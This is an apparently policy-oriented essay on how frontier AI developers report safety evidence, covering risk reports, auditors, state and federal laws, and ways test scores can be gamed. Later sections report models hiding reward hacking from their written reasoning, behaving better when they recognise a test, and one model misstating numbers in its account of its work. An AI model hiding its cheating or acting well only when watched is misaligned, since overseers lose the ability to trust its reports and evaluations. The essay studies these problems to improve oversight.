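METR had very different access for its two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, as it could with METR's reviews earlier in the year. For the section on automated research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed in its *Review of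 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed the threshold's definition in its safety policy since its previous risk report.

Anthropic's February report listed filters that check conversations in real time among its protections against biological weapons. The most serious disclosure in August was Anthropic's finding that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections of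 the February report. If a rule had required Anthropic to report what share of its traffic the filters checked, someone would have had to measure it and might have found the gap earlier.

Vague descriptions of safeguards can also mislead in smaller ways. In April, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system.

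### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google report mainly on individual models. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI's system cards cover the severe risks that its safety framework tracks and describe work by outside evaluators, including the American and British governments' AI testers. The cards also give scores for particular threats, much as Anthropic's do. Google also publishes scores, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

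Both companies, like Anthropic, still make many claims that readers cannot check. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that developers typically publish scores, summaries or chosen examples without enough material for anyone to repeat the test. For instance, when a company reports that outside red-teamers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes their methods or explains why it chose its threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite a 2025 index of company transparency that gave OpenAI and Google no points for disclosing basic information about their models.

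The system cards are hard to compare with Anthropic's risk reports because they serve a different purpose. A system card may show that a new model scored higher on a cyberattack test, whereas a company-wide report should also explain what that model can access inside the company and who is monitoring it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) allows a more even comparison. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR covered the same month at all four and stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions from the public version. OpenAI and Google thus had an outside assessment of their internal AI use, but METR wrote the argument, and the companies did not have to defend their own.

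### A narrow standard and a free-form one

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, covers how developers report chemical and biological benchmark results, the kind of evidence on which a safety case rests. Under the standard, developers explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and human experts performed, and how the results affected their conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and supplied a three-page template.

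Reed and colleagues found the missing elicitation details, human scores and confidence intervals by using STREAM to assess the three company reports from spring 2025. Three reports are a small sample, but these were unusually detailed, so typical reports from that time were probably worse. Applying the same checklist to all three made the omissions easy to find, and each company could have filled some of its gaps by following a rival's reporting practices.

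STREAM doesn't measure whether a test was worth running, so a developer could score well by describing an easy test perfectly. It also wouldn't have revealed the gap METR found in Anthropic's reasoning about research, because that gap was unrelated to how Anthropic reported a benchmark.

The G7 countries took nearly the opposite approach in the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint effort on AI policy that began in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to volunteer answers to 39 open-ended questions about how they manage AI risks, with no page limit or set structure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers.

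*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry et al., 2026), published by Brookings in January, reviews all 24 reports that companies had submitted by late November 2025. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide policies, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused on models. Eight companies wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of it. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, and some marked several questions "not applicable".

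The flexibility attracted a wide range of companies, including three with fewer than ten employees, and some found that writing the report helped them internally. But companies told the OECD they were unsure whether to describe their organisation or their AI systems. Bogen and colleagues concluded that the loose format limited comparison and left the reports' purpose and audience unclear. A reader comparing how thoroughly two developers tested for biological risk could find a general policy in one report and a link in the other.

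A ten-person start-up and OpenAI can't usefully fill in the same detailed form, so a voluntary scheme for both has good reason to be flexible. That reason is much weaker for a law covering a handful of frontier developers, which run similar tests on similar models. Regulators could standardize the format of the test results and let each developer write its own argument about what the results mean.

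### The Nimrod Review

Critics of safety cases in older industries have argued that they become paperwork, written to confirm what everyone already believes. Their best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet but had missed this danger.

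In the Nimrod Review, an official inquiry published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing its safety case had become a box-ticking exercise. BAE had left more than two-thirds of the hazards it identified open or unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had approved the work without checking it properly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, later argued more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

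METR thought the way Anthropic surveyed its staff could have biased the results. Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and it put the key question under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. However, METR found no reason in the summaries it saw to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone.

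Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger instead of reassurance. Defenders of safety cases add that a list of test results can be just as biased, because someone chooses the tests. Critics can at least dispute an explicit argument, as METR did when it objected that research could speed up dangerously without full automation.

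This defence depends on a critic who is competent and willing to object. QinetiQ's approval made the Nimrod case look better without making the aircraft safer. Developers can make objections easier by stating in advance what would prove them wrong, and METR criticised Anthropic for making too few testable predictions. The staff in the survey had named one important weakness of Opus 4.6, which was that it could not manage vague, week-long tasks by itself. If Anthropic had made that a formal claim in its safety case and specified the tasks, any model that completed them would have forced the company to write a new argument.

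## Auditors and government testers who see the detail

Most people who read a risk report couldn't judge the raw evidence behind it. They can rely on a short conclusion from someone who has examined that evidence, as investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without checking the receipts themselves. A law could therefore require only a brief report from a developer and have an auditor or a government tester inspect the evidence behind it.

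The value of that conclusion depends on what the inspector had to find out. A procedural audit checks whether the developer followed its own process, and a substantive audit checks whether the model is safe enough. Suppose Model M's developer promised in its framework to run the virology test ten times without a search tool, and to add safeguards if the average score reached 50%. It ran the test as promised and the average was 46%, so a procedural auditor would approve. A substantive auditor would ask why the model had no search tool, then test a version that had a search tool and no safety training, and find that it scored 67%.

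In the earlier invented example, a developer's own "acceptable risk" verdict lowered a regulator's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 9%. If procedural auditors approve the developers of 95% of safe models and 85% of dangerous ones, their approval would also lower the estimate from 10% to only about 9%. If substantive auditors clear 90% of safe models and 15% of dangerous ones, their approval would lower it to about 2%, as much as a low test score did. Nobody knows the real rates, but a regulator could learn as much from one sentence by an inspector who has tested the model properly as from a table of results.

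Procedural audits can still catch serious failures. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic was doing what it had described could have found the gap in its bioweapon filters without judging how dangerous the models were.

A developer can also comply fully with a framework that is too lax. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have inspectors check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal standards. Private firms might eventually do some of the compliance checks, but only the government could judge whether a framework is adequate, because that judgement shapes the next set of rules. That judgement also requires a standard, and none of the three state laws sets one.

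### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, largely matches California's law but adds an annual audit by an independent third party. According to METR's guide to the frontier AI laws, a large developer will need a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois from 1 January 2027, and the state can fine it $1,000 for each day it operates without one. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

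Whoever does the audit needs expertise in frontier model safety and has to work to generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor can't hold a financial stake in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the findings. The audit report has to contain:

- a conclusion on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and release reports
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to correct them
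- an assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the auditor's staff, methods and procedures for handling conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who may request access to the full text. The developer must keep the full text for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

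METR reads this as a procedural audit because the Act asks whether the developer "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section" and doesn't tell the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. That reading seems right, but the audit also covers the developer's release reports, which have to summarise its risk assessments and their results. An auditor could therefore find that Model M's developer ran the virology test 15 times and summarised only the ten lowest scores. This would make even a four-sentence summary more trustworthy than the same summary in California, where nobody has to compare it with the records.

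An auditor of Model M's developer might write:

> We examined the developer's compliance with its frontier AI framework over the past twelve months. In our opinion it substantially complied. In one material deviation, the developer gave outside red-teamers two weeks with Model M instead of the promised four, because it brought forward the release. We recommend that it agree the length of outside testing before it sets a release date.

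The Attorney General would now learn of a broken promise without suing for the records. But the auditor could leave out the 46% score, and nobody would know whether two more weeks of attacks would have broken the safeguards.

The audit also gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep a framework vague, since an auditor can't find a deviation from "appropriate testing". And it comes too late to affect a release. If a developer had its audit in January and launched a model in February, it could sell that model for eleven months before an auditor reviewed the testing.

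### The White House accord

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU's Code, are not among the six. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord contained promises but no dates, and that it still carries no penalties.

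On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

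Companies must hire auditors by the deadline, but as Stan points out, there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and the auditor would then start a month before the company had to have any internal standards to audit. The White House's phrase "monitor model safety" suggests a substantive audit, but a company and its auditor could easily agree on a procedural one, which is cheaper and less likely to produce unfavorable findings.

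Federal officials may already be doing more than the accord suggests. ARI writes in its plan that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI gives no source and is campaigning for published standards. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also describes the administration's current approach as effectively one of approval before release.

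If that is right, officials may be seeing a lot of evidence, but outsiders can't learn much from their decisions. A delayed release could mean testers had found a dangerous ability or only that they were behind schedule. Developers can't tell what evidence would satisfy the reviewers either. Banks complained that the Federal Reserve hid its stress-test models, but they at least knew they had to show they could survive a recession.

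### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give federal testing a legal basis. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July.

Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe these differences:

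| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model has to satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | The conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | The government has to approve each release | The government can block a dangerous model |

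The last row matters most if the regulator is short of staff. A model that nobody has time to examine stays off the market under a licensing system, but may go on sale if officials only have the power to block it. Developers would push hard for quick approvals under MONITOR but have little reason to complain about a slow regulator under FRONTIER.

Developers would file much the same documents as they do under state law. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors of SAFE list safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency. The July version of FRONTIER required a public report, with redactions allowed, on each new model's capabilities, uses and risk assessments. It also required reports to the government on catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and set penalties of up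 to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The extra detail would come from people who inspected the models and the company's records and could follow up on anything that looked odd.

SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, its evaluators would need figures like those in the compute breakdown, not just a quarterly summary. For example, they would need to know how many experiments models had designed and how many changes people had reviewed.

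The July version of FRONTIER divided the inspection between two outsiders. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, a licensed verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. A third-party auditor would then certify that the developer was following it. This division would fill the largest gap in Illinois's audit, under which no one has the job of objecting if Model M's developer promises a test without a search tool. The verifier would still have to recognise a weak test from its description, which is harder than running a better one.

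Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its main weakness is that most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the delayed provisions would start in July 2028, six months after Illinois's audit requirement begins.

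### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. If this led the substantive auditors in the earlier example to clear 60% of dangerous models instead of 15%, their approval would lower the regulator's estimate only to about 7%.

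Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the findings doesn't solve this, because the developer still chooses whom to hire the following year. Reviewers chosen by a company do sometimes criticize it. METR disputed important parts of Anthropic's reports, although Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But METR would lose its reputation if it approved everything. A commercial firm with two or three large clients has more reason to approve their reports, because it might otherwise lose its business.

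The Federation would use a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding, so that clients did not pay their auditors directly. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release. The idea grew out of a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. If every company paid into a common fund, no single company could dismiss a strict tester. But all of them would still benefit from easy tests, and a body they controlled could provide them.

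ARI proposes phasing in private examiners. At first the government would carry out every examination. Once there were enough competent private firms, each developer would also choose an accredited firm for each area of risk. Later, two private firms would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, and the government would still do some of the examinations itself.

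With two examinations of the same model, a regulator can look for bias as researchers did when several banks estimated the default risk of one loan. The sample would be much smaller, since five developers and ARI's five areas of risk give only 25 pairs of examinations. Suppose the two examiners disagreed in four pairs, and the one chosen by the developer was more lenient each time. Even if neither kind of examiner tended to be more lenient, all four disagreements would go in the same direction one time in eight. The regulator couldn't prove a general bias from that, but it could read the four files to see why the examiners disagreed.

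Two other provisions affect how careful auditors would be. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version of FRONTIER would have required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on auditors' independence. These reports would help only if the investigators could read the auditors' working papers as well as their contracts. A draft bill from June, which preceded FRONTIER, included a liability shield for verifiers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Few firms might accept the work without a shield, because one missed danger could bankrupt them, but a shield would also give them less to lose from a careless approval.

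### A shortage of testers

Supporters of private verification argue that the government couldn't verify AI products itself even with more money. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a defence of the June draft, says this is because "the tests don't exist yet". The Foundation for American Innovation expects private specialists to have more expertise and capacity than officials, and thinks competition would keep them improving. Under the June draft, verifiers would have monitored risks continuously and reported to CAISI at least twice a year. If verifiers found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it.

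Competition encourages verification firms to invent better tests if buyers want them, but a developer choosing its own verifier may prefer one whose tests are quick and rarely find anything. Competition is more likely to improve tests where the government assigns the verifier, or where a regulator compares firms' results and withdraws licences from those that miss too much.

The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that with roughly five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one by a private industry that doesn't yet exist. It also warned that a rule holding back releases until CAISI has assessed them would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. ARI agrees that no healthy market of verifiers exists today. It expects the government to run short of capacity to carry out all the examinations before it runs short of expertise,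 and suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

For the next few years, the case for government testers looks stronger. Private firms can pay more, but they would be hiring from the same small group of specialists, and the government would still need its own experts to license them and notice bad work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticised the July bill for leaving the office that would run the licensing system largely undefined. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) describes how AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, a problem that neither arrangement solves. An auditor can follow generally accepted standards, as Illinois requires, and still use a test that no longer distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one.

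### What inspectors are allowed to see

The reliability of an inspector's conclusion also depends on the inspector's access. In Illinois the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may make auditors work on its premises, restrict copying and require confidentiality. These precautions are sensible for files that describe how to get round a model's safeguards, but they can slow an inspection badly, as researchers found when they reanalysed Study 329 through a remote desktop.

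The EU's Code gives more guidance on access for a model's evaluators. METR's guide lists what they may need, including versions of the model with minimal safeguards, the model's written reasoning and internal activations, details of its training data, and earlier test results. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Such access would give a tester a fair chance of finding Model M's 67% score, but developers can limit it where it would put the model's security at risk.

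Inspectors based inside a company could ask for more information as questions came up. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. Close supervision can still fail if the company decides what its supervisors see, as happened at JPMorgan in the London Whale case. Evaluators inside an AI company would need a complete list of the models it was running, including unreleased ones, and the right to choose which to test.

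## Whether more detail makes reports harder to game

A developer can make a dangerous model look safe without falsifying anything, by running a test several times and reporting only the score it likes best. If the law requires developers to report every score, leaving any out is illegal.

### Reporting the lowest of ten scores

Take an invented model whose true score on a test of dangerous abilities is 60, meaning its average over a very large number of runs. The limit for a safe model is 55. Each run's score differs from the true one by a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. An honest developer that runs the test once has an 11% chance of a falsely reassuring result:

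> P(one run below 55) = Φ((55 − 60) / 4) = Φ(−1.25) ≈ 0.106

Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies to the left of z, counted in standard deviations from the centre. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, it needs just one lucky run:

> P(lowest of ten below 55) = 1 − (1 − 0.106)^10 ≈ 0.67

If it reports all ten scores and the regulator averages them, the high and low errors mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the average is 4 / √10, or about 1.26:

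> P(average of ten below 55) = Φ(−5 / 1.26) ≈ 0.00004

The dangerous model passes 67% of the time when the developer picks the lowest of ten scores, but about once in 25,000 times when the regulator averages all ten.

Picking the lowest score also makes a pass less informative. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is this dangerous and a 90% chance that its true score is a safe 50. A pass on a single run lowers the chance of danger to 1.3%, while a pass on the lowest of ten runs lowers it only to 7%. The reported score could be 54 in both cases, so the regulator needs to know how many runs the developer did.

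The figure for the average assumes that the errors in the ten runs are independent. They often won't be, because all ten runs may use the same 100 questions, and the model might happen to do unusually badly on those. If half the variance in the errors is common to all the runs, the average falls below the limit about 5% of the time, over a thousand times more often than if the errors were independent.

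A consistent bias is worse still. If testing the model without tools lowered every score by eight points, the model would pass 77% of the time on one run and 99% of the time on the average of ten. The extra runs would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer. The regulator would need a description of the method to notice the problem.

The calculation also assumes that the developer reports every run. A developer that ran the test 50 times and reported only the ten lowest scores, as if they were the full set, would typically report an average of about 54.5. Selective publication of antidepressant trials misled doctors in the same way.

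### Effort goes to what the regulator measures

More detailed rules can also encourage gaming, because developers may work on what they have to report and neglect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied this problem for an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples was the American debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina had given pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

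In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and finds them equally tiring. The employer pays:

> pay = fixed wage + a × measured result

If a is above zero, only time on the measured task earns the worker more money, so the worker spends every hour on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to set a at zero and pay a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the other task well.

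A frontier AI developer with ten safety researchers could face the same choice. Some would run the tests it must report, while the others would look for dangers that no existing test covers. If the value of their work is the product of the two groups' sizes, an even split gives 25. If permission to release the model depends only on the reported tests, the company might put nine people on those, which would lower the value to 9 but make the report look better.

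How much this matters depends on whether the measured and unmeasured tasks compete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive if doing it makes the unmeasured one easier. Thorough elicitation probably has this effect, because testers who try hard to draw out a model's abilities also learn about dangers they weren't looking for. They learn very little by training a model to refuse the questions in a particular benchmark. A regulator therefore has more to gain from asking how hard the testers tried than from rewarding low scores.

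The theory is also about rewarding results, and a regulator can collect 30 test results without making the release depend on each one. The German banks underestimated defaults mainly on loans where the estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. But a developer will try to guess which results matter, and if the regulator never acts on any of them, the developer has little reason to improve. In the model, a fixed wage works only because people are willing to do some of the important work without a bonus.

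Summary reports can be gamed too. If a company can release its model after writing "acceptable risk", it is judged on that verdict, and writing the verdict takes far less work than passing a test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. For AI, outside testers could run the standard tests while the developer's staff, who would have no pass mark to meet, searched for unknown dangers. The staff would still need some protection from managers who would prefer that they not find dangers.

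### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a model showed fewer signs of cheating while probably cheating more. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote down before it answered. The run was not an experiment with reporting rules.

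The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used related terms, fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggested a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

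In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The experiment was small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

A badly designed rule could push companies into the same mistake, even though they don't respond to regulators the way a model responds to training. If a regulator made developers report how often their models admitted to cheating, and treated a lower number as safer, a developer could improve its report by training its models not to admit cheating. The count is still useful if nobody is rewarded for lowering it, and the regulator should ask for it alongside a measure of cheating that doesn't rely on what the models admit.

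### Models that recognise tests

A developer can report every run honestly and still mislead a regulator if its model behaves better when it detects a test. A one-sentence verdict would then be wrong, and full transcripts would also mislead, because they would accurately record the model's good behaviour during testing.

Models are now fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Given one of each at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

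This is evidence about what models can do when asked. It doesn't show how often they think about the question unprompted or act on the answer, and the evidence on that is much less settled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study which found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It cites another which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

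Newer models may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% when a sentence at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.2, the same sentence cut the rate from 34% to 7%. peralice called the work very tentative and tried only this sentence, because such tests are expensive, choosing it because it made the test so obvious. Still, a developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence in the prompt would report 7%, and all its transcripts would support the figure.

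People who read the transcripts can also be misled. peralice at first thought the automated grader had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating in some other runs, because the model's account of its work seemed so honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misstated numbers in its own code. An official with eight minutes for each transcript could easily make the same mistake.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. In 43% of the transcripts from automated audits of Mythos 5.2, it found signs that recognising a test had shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company gave almost no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator can't correct for the effect without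 that information. As Li and colleagues point out, a model might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

At least one outside evaluator decided that it couldn't assess a frontier model's alignment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model's outputs described the situation as a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A regulator would learn more from that decision than from a long table of good scores.

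Developers could make reports harder to game by publishing, beside each test result, a measure of how easily a model can recognise the test as a test, as Li and colleagues recommend. They could also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, as peralice did, and report both rates. But if the model recognises both versions as tests, it may behave equally well in both.

Testers with access to a model's internals can go further. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what they had trained the model to do, but a regulator would have to find out whether the method worked on a model whose behaviour outside tests was unknown.

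### Declared tests and checks the developer can't predict

To stop developers choosing among results, a regulator could make them file a plan before testing that states the version of the model, the questions, the tools, the number of runs, the limit and how they will combine the scores. The method of combining scores matters when there are many tests. If a safe model with a true score of 50 took 20 different tests, each with the limit and errors of the earlier example, about two scores would land above the limit by chance. A developer that hadn't said beforehand how it would treat such results could dismiss any high score as chance, even one that reflected a real danger.

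A developer could test its model in secret, find settings that reliably produce low scores, and then declare those settings for the official run. Secret tests wouldn't help if the errors were purely random, because a low score on one run doesn't make a low score on the next more likely. The dangerous model would still have an 11% chance of passing the official run. Drug companies can't easily rehearse a trial with hundreds of patients, but an AI company can run a benchmark overnight. An itemised account of the company's compute might reveal a large hidden project, but a few hundred short questions would use too little compute to notice.

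Developers also need permission to add tests later. Cheng noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for that ability didn't exist yet. A developer should be able to report such a test as a late addition without appearing to have broken its plan.

Random sampling prevents a developer from hand-picking the answers that illustrate its results, if the regulator draws the sample. The EU's five samples per evaluation can expose common flaws, but a sample of any size can only include records that the developer has listed.

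The regulator could also choose which results to check after a report arrives. If a report contains 30 results and the regulator picks three at random, a developer that falsified one of them has a 10% chance of being caught, and one that falsified five has a 43% chance. The developer can't prepare honest records for only those three, because it doesn't know which ones the regulator will pick. Experts would never need to look at most of the other 27.

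The regulator could run a similar check with new questions. Suppose Model M scored 46% on its developer's 100 questions and 62% on 200 that the regulator wrote after receiving the report. The margin of error on that 16-point difference is about 12 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The developer might have trained the model to fail or refuse the original questions, or the new ones might be easier. The regulator could find out which by giving both sets to another company's model.

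A developer might try to escape these checks by calling its records too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues expected some researchers to do this under their plan for conference papers, so the plan would let reviewers challenge any claim that evidence was too sensitive to share. A regulator with the right to see the full records needs this protection less, though it would still have to judge what the public could safely see.

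### Fines and whistleblowers

Penalties for false statements have to make up for the low chance of being caught. If a developer has a 10% chance of being caught and cares only about money, a fine will deter it only if the fine is more than ten times what it gains by lying. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter lies worth up to $100,000, which is very little compared with the revenue from releasing a frontier model a week early. A €300 million fine, the most the EU could impose on a company with €10 billion in turnover, would deter lies worth up to €30 million. Damage to the company's reputation would raise both limits.

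Fines also work better when the law requires detail. A developer that reports "the model scored 54, below our limit of 55" has told the truth even if that was the lowest of ten scores. California forbids misleading statements as well as false ones, but the state would have to persuade a court that leaving out the other nine was misleading, and that the company hadn't acted in good faith. If the developer had to report how many times it ran the test and wrote "once", the state could prove the statement false by finding a second run.

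If the law punishes bad reports but doesn't require particular tests, a developer can also protect itself by not looking for dangers. The EU's Code discourages this by requiring evaluations for its listed risks. Under California's law, a company with a vague framework can more easily skip a test.

A regulator may need a whistleblower to find that second run, because it can't ask for records that it doesn't know exist. Detailed reports also help whistleblowers. An employee who remembers a score of 61 can see that it is missing from a table of "all runs", but would find it much harder to show that "acceptable risk" was a lie. If 12 people knew about the missing run and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would come forward is 46%, compared with 14% if only three people knew. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is doubtful in a small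 team whose members have the same manager and own valuable shares in the company.

Whistleblowers can only report what they have noticed. As developers hand more of their testing to AI agents, fewer employees may see each test run, and they may all miss cases where a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

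## What detail costs and whether regulators can use it

A rule that requires developers to list every run and keep their records open to spot checks is harder to game than one that requires only their conclusions. It also costs more, and the money is wasted if the regulator has no staff to read what developers submit.

### Estimates of the burden

The closest to an official US estimate is in the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, which Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates as 333 hours each. Three industry groups objected that the true burden would be much higher. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, thought companies might have to pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year.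 Assuming a rate of $150 an hour, that is at least 3,800 hours, or eleven times the 333 hours. But Wan doesn't build frontier models, and trade groups have a reason to make a rule sound expensive.

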